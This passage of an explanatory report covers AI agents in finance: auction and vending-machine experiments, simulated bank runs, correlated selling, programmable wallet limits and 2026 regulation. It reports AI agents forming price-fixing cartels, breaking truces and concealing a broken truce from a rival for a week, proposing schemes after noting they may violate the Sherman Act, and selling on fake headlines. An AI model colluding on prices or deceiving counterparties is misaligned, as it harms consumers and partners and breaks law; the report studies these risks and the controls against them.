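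A smaller experiment is closer to liquidation. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. In theory, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the value each, so the seller got about 77%. Agents told instead that higher bids win more often kept 0.6% each, and the seller got almost the full value. MakerDAO's ordinary auctions in 2019 and 2020 typically brought in about 97% of the market price, so one sentence in a prompt could reduce the seller's proceeds by more than the normal costs of bidding do.

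### Price agreements between vending machines

Agents that can send messages sometimes make explicit agreements. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, competing agents each run a vending machine at the same location, with instructions to do whatever it takes to have as much money as possible after a year. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

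These agreements did not always last. In a later contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. If 100 customers had split evenly among three machines at $2.15, each agent would have made about $22. An agent that attracted all 100 by charging a cent less would have made $64.

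Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that after Opus 5 broke a truce with Kimi, it did not tell Kimi for a week, during which Kimi faced low prices from both rivals.

The GPT-4 agents kept prices high without any way to make an agreement, while the vending agents made agreements and broke them, so a promise is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This arrangement is more likely to last than a promise alone because the supplier can punish anyone who cheats by withdrawing the discount.

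Willingness to fix prices varied even between models from the same company. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models, apparently because it expected to be punished. The model dismissed one scheme as "risky and probably against the rules". But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price fixing in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

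Opus 5 identified that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar schemes anyway. The results are weaker evidence of what agents would do in a real business, because models may treat a simulation as a game and these instructions reward ruthlessness. But an operator who tells a trading agent only to maximize profit gives it much the same goal.

### Depositors that run

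An agent can also harm a group by protecting itself. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested this in FRAIL, a simulation with three games. In each game, everyone does well if enough agents leave their money in or contribute. All the agents in a game run on the same model, and by default they cannot communicate.

The bank-run game lasts 12 rounds and has 15 depositors, who hold one unit each on average. The bank holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. The assets pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. A depositor can withdraw 1.00 at any time or wait for 1.114. The bank fails if it cannot pay a withdrawal or if its cash and the final value of its assets no longer cover what it has promised.

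By these figures, the bank can survive until depositors have withdrawn about 8.5 of the 15 units. If it fails at that point, those who stayed get about 0.84 each. Ignoring the option to withdraw later, staying is better only if the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw should withdraw before they do.

In the debt game, a borrower owes money to eight lenders, and two of the loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend it by a round. Most of the borrower's wealth is in assets that mature from round 4 onwards and fetch only 0.70 per unit if sold early. This game is even more fragile, because the borrower becomes narrowly insolvent if both lenders in round 1 demand repayment. In 26 of the 29 failures without special arrangements, the borrower failed before its first assets matured.

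The crowdfunding game has 15 investors, and a project needs 14 units to start. An investor who pledges early gives up interest they could earn elsewhere but gets the pledge back if the project never starts. Hesitation is less harmful here because nobody has to sell anything at a loss.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models five times in each game: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3. They then added three ways for agents to commit their money. The bank, borrower or founder pays agents to commit, asks them to commit without paying, or the agents form their own coalition. The table shows how many of 35 games failed.

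| | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid, requested by the center | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 (77%) | 16 (46%) | 10 (29%) | 9 (26%) |
| Debt | 29 (83%) | 17 (49%) | 13 (37%) | 15 (43%) |
| Crowdfunding | 8 (23%) | 1 (3%) | 5 (14%) | 5 (14%) |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Without commitments, DeepSeek's bank survived all five times, but its borrower failed all five. Both GPT models lost every bank-run and debt game. Terra's bank failed even when the depositors could form a coalition. Five runs per combination are too few to rank the models precisely, but a model that behaved safely in one type of game clearly could not be trusted to do so in another.

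Part of the failure rate comes from the design. Each round, agents report a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation randomly determines whether they do. If every depositor reported 7% in each of the 12 rounds, about 58% would have left by the end, enough to bring down the bank. The instructions also suggest that heavy withdrawals may signal danger. Still, mild caution does not explain everything, since the reported probability rose towards 53% when there were no commitments.

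Payments worked less well than one might expect because the money promised to depositors adds to the bank's debts, so the bank offers it sparingly and has less room for losses. Games succeeded 82% of the time when agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of this to confidence, because agents who see others commit have less reason to withdraw. Arithmetic may explain just as much, because once depositors have locked up about 6.5 of the 15 units, the rest cannot withdraw enough to make the bank insolvent. Coalitions locked up an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone. The commitments also gave agents newer information than they had in the ordinary game, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the contract from that of the information.

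The failures occurred under more than one set of financial conditions. With higher asset returns and more cash, four of the models still saved the bank in only 3 of 20 games. In harsher conditions, coalitions saved it in 15 of 20. But no game mixed different models, so the study does not show whether a more varied group would be less likely to run.

Aave's depositors faced a related choice in April 2026, when early withdrawals left less for everyone else in the WETH pool. Unlike the simulated bank, Aave did not have to sell its loans at a loss to pay depositors, so late withdrawers mostly faced a delay. A smart contract could enforce a commitment to stay, but it would have to be in place before the bad news. Early commitments also helped most in the simulation.

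### Selling at the same moment

Agents can also damage a market by following the same rules at the same time, even if none of them considers what the others will do. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage shares for many clients, using the actual returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The simulated advisers follow rules and are not language models, but their views are correlated to a degree that other researchers measured in real models.

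At first sight, reliance on a few AI providers looks like the main danger. The paper calculates how many independent investors the advisers' views amount to:

independent investors = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the part of a view that is specific to the client (0.4), c is the part of the models' variation that all providers share (0.48), and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In September 2026 one provider had about 80% of chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. The result is 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are, and it would rise to only 3.5 with countless providers of equal size.

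But adding AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling. An adviser that prefers one company to another sells the second to buy the first, which moves individual prices but takes little money out of the market as a whole. Risk rules, however, can make advisers cut a client's total shareholding. Half of the simulated advisers keep a client's expected price swings below a limit. If a client has $60,000 in shares and a limit that corresponds to market swings of 20% a year, the adviser sells a third of the shares, or $20,000, when measured swings rise to 30%. Other advisers with the same rule read the same measurement and sell too, whichever AI provider they use. A smaller group of advisers halves its clients' holdings after a 15% loss.

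Kohli measures the damage by the five-day market fall that the AI advisers' own trades cause in the worst 1% of cases. That fall is about 1.4% when the advisers manage 5% of the market and about 2.2% when they manage 15%. It is 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the fall caused by conventional automated advisers with the same views, which review each client once a month on different days.

The paper then compares possible remedies, with the advisers managing 5% of the market.

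| Change | Effect on the advisers' worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Strong random variation in each adviser's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A limit on advisers' trading after heavy activity | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The trading limit, which the paper calls a participation breaker, starts when the advisers' trades reach 20% of a day's volume and then holds them to 10%. It was active on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with varied settings and slower trades, because the advisers' trades seldom reached the threshold. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and it reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

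The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every adviser limited price swings, varied settings cut the worst falls by 65%, and slower trades cut them by 19%. When every adviser sold after losses, slower trades cut the worst falls by 34%, and varied settings had no clear effect.

The number of providers does matter if only one of them fails. Kohli fed false bad news to a provider that served 80% of the advisers, and the market fell by about 1.05%. The same error at one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. When all providers received the false news, their number made little difference.

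This is a calibrated simulation, and some of its assumptions favor its main conclusion. The risk rules are separate from the AI models, so changing the provider cannot change when an adviser sells to reduce risk. If a language model made that decision, the choice of provider might matter much more. Kohli also had to assume how many advisers use each rule and how much of the market they manage. Each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, which keeps sales from triggering more sales indefinitely. No trader in the model deliberately buys from or sells ahead of the advisers.

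When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with advisers managing 10% of the market, the advisers deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. The remedies reduced this additional fall to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6. The simulation also has no borrowing. On October 10, 2025, exchanges had to sell the positions of heavily indebted traders at once, so the same remedies might have worked less well then.

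### What carries over to liquidation auctions

Some conditions for tacit collusion exist in liquidation auctions. The same few keepers may meet in thousands of auctions, and every bid is public, so one bot could detect another's higher bid and respond to it. But the experiments with GPT-4 used the same two agents for 300 rounds, whereas on a blockchain anyone can open a new account and join. If a newcomer can pay with a flash loan, two colluding bots cannot easily keep a cheap lot to themselves. Collusion through punishment is therefore most plausible where taking part requires a lot of money or special software.

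Whether bots can collude also depends on the type of sale. When a protocol sets a fixed discount, bots have no price to agree on, although they could take turns. In a Dutch auction, bots that agreed to wait for a lower price would each have an incentive to buy just before the others, much like the vending agent that charged $2.14.

The learning error that Dou and colleagues describe may carry over more easily, because it requires neither agreement nor punishment. Crashes are rare, and their results vary widely. A bot that lost money in one crash might bid too little in the next, and other bots trained on the same history might do the same. New bidders would help only if they used different data or methods.

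Identical bots can still compete in an auction. If two keepers both have costs of 2%, each can push the other's bid up to 98% of the market price. But if a shared fault stops both, the next bidder may need a much larger discount, or there may be no other bidder. If most bots run the same code, the number active in a calm month is a poor guide to this danger.

The remedies for synchronized selling work better for agents that manage their owners' loans than for the liquidation itself. A lender that spread a sale over five days could end up with bad debt, since ETH can lose a fifth of its value in one day. An agent that starts repaying while the loan is still safe has more time. If thousands of these agents all acted at a health factor of 1.15, they would sell together, whereas starting at different health factors between 1.10 and 1.40 would spread the sales out. The agents that started at the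 lowest health factors would take more risk, because a sudden price fall could push their loans' health factors below 1 before they had sold enough.

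## Limits placed on AI agents that can spend and trade

To repay its owner's loan in time, an agent needs permission to spend money, and without further limits it could send that money to a stranger. Developers have designed wallets that restrict what an agent can spend, and regulators are asking whether trading by AI agents needs similar limits. The question now affects ordinary investors. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* lists services for AI agents from the brokerage Public (March 31, 2026), Robinhood (May 27), the exchange Coinbase (June 11) and SoFi (late June).

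### How a programmable wallet limits an agent

Whoever holds the private key to an ordinary Ethereum account can spend everything in it. In a programmable wallet, a smart contract holds the money and checks each request before paying. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which works only for certain actions and expires on a set date.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payment systems for AI agents, recommends spending caps, time limits, lists of permitted assets and recipients, human approval above a threshold, and a way to revoke the agent's authority in an emergency. These limits should be enforced as close to the wallet as possible. A contract can check a payment against a number or a list, but not whether the purchase is sensible, so that judgement needs other tools, such as alerts for unusual payments and referral to a person.

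A limit coded into the smart contract still applies when the language model makes a mistake or is manipulated, but a limit written only in the prompt may fail.

### One purchase and six checks

Suppose an owner puts $50,000 of dollar tokens into a programmable wallet and gives an AI agent a key that works for one week. The agent may buy ETH on one exchange, pay one market data supplier, and repay the owner's loan at one lending protocol. On Wednesday, ETH is at $1,400, and the agent has spent $3,200 since midnight. It now asks to buy $1,400 of ETH.

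| Check | Setting | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Key expiry | Sunday at midnight | Still valid |
| Recipient and action | The exchange, the supplier and the lending protocol | Permitted |
| Cap per transaction | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| Cap per day | $5,000 | $3,200 + $1,400 = $4,600 |
| Simulation | For purchases, only dollar tokens may leave and only ETH may arrive | $1,400 leaves, 0.99 ETH arrives |
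| Owner's approval | Above $1,000 | The owner confirms |

Simulation runs the transaction on a private copy of the blockchain to show what would leave and enter the wallet. The purchase passes all six checks. If the owner later notices a problem, revoking the session key blocks all further requests but doesn't recover the $1,400.

The same settings stop some bad requests and miss others.

| Request | What stops it |
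|---|---|
| Send $500 to a stranger who begs on X | The recipient list |
| Buy $2,600 of ETH | The cap per transaction |
| Make a sixth $900 purchase in one day | The cap per day |
| Pay the supplier $1,800 for a worthless report | The owner, if they look closely |
| Pay $900 to a nearly empty pool on the exchange for $818 of ETH | Nothing |
| Pay the supplier $50 for useless data, 100 times a day | Nothing |
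| Let the exchange's contract withdraw an unlimited amount later | Nothing |

The small payments could cost the most. A hundred payments of $50 reach the $5,000 daily cap, and seven such days cost $35,000, or 70% of the wallet, with no payment large enough to need approval. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge," 2026), a survey of payments between agents, distinguishes simple allowances from policies that track the rate or running total of spending. An $8,000 cap on the week's total would have limited the loss to that amount.

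The overpriced purchase passes because the simulation checks which tokens move but not whether the price is fair. The owner could require each purchase to return tokens worth at least 98% of what the agent spends, at market prices. The transaction should enforce this minimum, because the price can change after the simulation and before the transaction is included in a block, as it does in a sandwich attack. If the minimum is too strict, purchases will often fail in a volatile market.

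Minimum returns and dollar caps both depend on a reliable market price. At Moonwell's faulty price, an agent could have sent $22,000 of cbETH under a $2,000 cap. A cap in tokens avoids this problem, but the owner has to adjust it as prices change.

The last request in the table gives permission for a later withdrawal. Granting it moves no money, so it counts as $0 towards both caps and looks harmless in the simulation. The wallet needs a separate limit on such permissions.

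Most of the evidence for these controls comes from incidents where they were missing, such as the theft from Grok's wallet. A recipient list would not have suited Lobstar Wilde's giveaways, but a cap of a few hundred dollars per gift would have prevented its largest mistake. Direct tests are scarce. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, that existing benchmarks do not jointly test irreversible payments, dealings between agents and slow manipulation.

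### Halts and loss limits outside the model

Payment caps also do little to stop many agents from selling at once. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position in a stock and then showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same after reading the fake press release from 2000 that erased $2.2 billion of Emulex's market value in 16 minutes.

When 400 agents that made these decisions traded in a simulated market, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Two controls removed both effects: an automatic halt that freezes orders without input from the model, and hard loss limits enforced outside the model. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline.

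This is decent evidence that a halt should not wait for a language model's answer, but the simulated agents each sold their whole position in a single order, which is close to the worst case. A badly designed loss limit could also worsen a crash, since Kohli's simulated advisers deepened market falls partly by selling after losses.

None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed included a halt that works without the model. Seven had released their code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. But none of that code could place real orders, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. Banks may not be much better prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

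### Payment standards for agents

Agents that buy from other programs need a common way to agree on a price and pay. Mao and colleagues compare seven standards for doing this.

| Standard | How it works | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A website answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and asks again | Early use, led by Coinbase |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Works like x402, but can tie each payment to one exact request and gives a receipt | In use on the blockchain Tempo |
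| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The agent declares a payment, and a verifier compares the declaration with the transaction | Proposal without wide adoption |
| Agent Commerce Protocol | A contract holds the money until an evaluator agent accepts the work | In use on Virtuals Protocol |
| ERC-8183 | Turns a similar procedure into an Ethereum standard | Draft |
| ERC-8004 | Gives agents an identity and a reputation | Draft, with limited use |
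| OKX Agent Payments Protocol | Covers negotiation, billing and disputes | New, with some features still to come |

Mao and colleagues judge the standards in five areas: agent reliability, payment authorization, trust between agents, market manipulation and legal compliance. No standard covers all five. They also credit ERC-8004 with spending limits, but this is doubtful because the standard mainly concerns identity and reputation.

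Most of these standards help ensure that the right party receives the agreed payment, but not that the agent was right to agree to it. AP2's comparison would catch a decimal point misplaced between the declaration and the transaction. It might not have caught Lobstar Wilde's error, because the agent could have declared the wrong amount and then sent it. Evaluator agents create a further risk, since a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it.

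Algithami proposes adding a common format for stating what a transaction should achieve, and a record of how the wallet's rules led it to allow or block each payment. Such a record would have helped outsiders investigate Aave's error in March 2026.

Both surveys warn against relying on a person to step in. Algithami notes that a compromised agent could empty a wallet before anyone reacted. Mao and colleagues reject the assumption that "a human can intervene" when an agent is autonomous. Their conclusion follows partly from their definition, which counts an agent as autonomous only if nobody approves its individual transactions. Still, Moonwell's 30-second exploit supports the point about speed.

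A second AI agent could approve payments faster than a person, but if both agents use the same language model, a single attack may work on both.

### Rules that already apply to trading programs

Regulated firms have had to check automated orders for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The European Union has applied detailed rules to investment firms' algorithmic trading since 2018. The EU defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the terms of orders with little or no human involvement, so these rules cover a firm's AI agents as well as its rule-driven bots.

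| | US Market Access Rule | EU rules | Programmable wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have the checks | Brokers with market access | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Nobody, as the owner decides |
| Size | Limits on each order and on total exposure | Limits on each order's value and volume | Caps per transaction and per day |
| Price | Rejects orders outside set limits | Rejects orders outside set limits | Only if the owner adds a check |
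| Repetition | Rejects apparent duplicates | Stops a strategy after a set number of repeats | Only if the owner adds a check |
| Emergency stop | No explicit kill switch | The firm must be able to cancel all open orders at once | The owner revokes the key |

The EU limit on repetition addresses the small payments that the example wallet missed. A firm's system must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, and an employee must restart it. A wallet could likewise stop the data purchases after the tenth payment.

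In the US, the broker generally has to keep direct control of the checks, so neither a customer nor the customer's agent can loosen them. A blockchain has no broker, so the wallet's owner chooses the limits. However, the US checks mainly protect brokers and markets, and an agent could pass all of them while steadily losing its owner's savings through normal-sized trades at market prices.

Rules of this kind help only if firms apply them properly. In August 2012, with the Market Access Rule in force, the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC later found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it.

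### What regulators and legislators did in 2026

British officials began the year by defending the existing rules. On April 1, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). By June 30 the emphasis had changed. Breeden said in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that involving a human in every action was unlikely to be realistic. Reuters (Seers, 2026) described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had considered existing rules sufficient.

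Breeden also asked, as a research question, whether markets need kill switches that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents make them trade alike. Breeden left open how people should consent to a series of purchases and who should pay for a mistaken one. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should treat AI agents.

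In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee believes agents still have limited use in critical financial functions and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also warned that agents could speed up deposit withdrawals even if each one worked as intended. The depositors in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank runs behaved similarly.

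In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of how much independence firms give their agents. About 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within set restrictions, 22% reported conditional autonomy, and only 2% reported broad autonomy. The categories overlap, and the firms that answered may not represent the whole industry.

The FCA, which supervises how firms treat customers, prefers to apply its existing rules. Its chief data officer said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the FCA would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing under its senior managers regime. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, likewise argues against rushing to write new rules, although it expects harm to spread more easily from single firms to the whole system. Holding managers responsible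 prevents a bank from blaming its software, but it offers less help to people who run their own agents outside any regulated firm.

In the United States, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions on June 23. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the effort, asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or approvals and logs for trades. They also asked whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer's AI agent places the order, what liability the agent's developer bears, and when either the agent or its developer would have to register. The letter cited no trading losses. Its main evidence was the platforms' disclosures that they do not control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect.

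The letter requested answers by July 31, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), written on August 13, found no public reply. The questions about responsibility deserve an early answer, because a broker that disclaims all control over agents has little reason to build limits for them.

### When waiting for approval costs money

Human approval can catch mistakes that no fixed limit covers, such as the $1,800 payment for a worthless report. It is most useful when a payment is large, unusual and irreversible. But people get tired of approving requests and may stop reading them. Reviewers can also miss an obvious error, as Moonwell's did.

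Approval can also come too late. The loan in the first worked example has 10 ETH of collateral, a debt of $14,000 and a liquidation price of $1,750 per ETH. Suppose an agent is meant to act when the health factor falls to 1.05, which happens at $1,837.50. Repaying about $1,220 would raise the health factor to 1.15 and lower the liquidation price to about $1,600. The repayment exceeds the $1,000 threshold, so the agent has to wait for the owner, and the loan can be liquidated if ETH falls to $1,750 first.

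Bots can liquidate the loan if ETH falls another 4.8%. If the price drops at a steady 13% a day, the owner has about nine hours to answer. In a crash like that of October 10, 2025, the owner could have only minutes. If the answer comes too late, the liquidation bonus costs the borrower $350.

If the owner would spot every wrong request, approval is worth having when

chance that the request is wrong × loss if it is > chance that approval is late × cost of the delay

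If the owner is late one time in five, waiting for approval costs an average of $70 per request. If a wrong payment loses $1,220 that nobody can recover, requiring approval is worth that cost only when more than 5.7% of requests are wrong. If a wrong payment could take the wallet's whole $50,000, approval is worth the cost once more than 0.14% are wrong. Strict caps on payments therefore reduce the need for approval.

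The owner can avoid most of this conflict by setting different rules for different actions. Repaying the owner's own loan cannot send money to a thief, and the worst likely result is a wallet short of cash for something else. The wallet could allow these repayments immediately, up to a cap, but require approval for new loans, withdrawals and large purchases. It could also wait a day before adding a recipient to the list, since few new recipients are urgent. LlamaRisk planned a similar delay for Aave's manual updates.

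This exception is safe only for the repayment itself. An agent that must first sell ETH to fund the repayment may sell at a very low price, and someone who can push the price down could trigger the sale on purpose. Acting quickly also doesn't help if the first sign of trouble is a wrong oracle price. At Moonwell in February 2026, bots acted before even an agent with full authority could have reacted.

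An emergency stop raises a similar difficulty. An AI agent may run on several cloud services at once, so there is often no single off-switch, as Bank of England staff explain in Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025). Revoking the agent's key is simpler, because one contract controls the money. But revocation is itself a transaction, which can get stuck when the network is congested, and it leaves any open loan unmanaged. An owner who gives an agent a leveraged position should therefore have a replacement ready, such as a rule-driven bot whose key permits only repayment.
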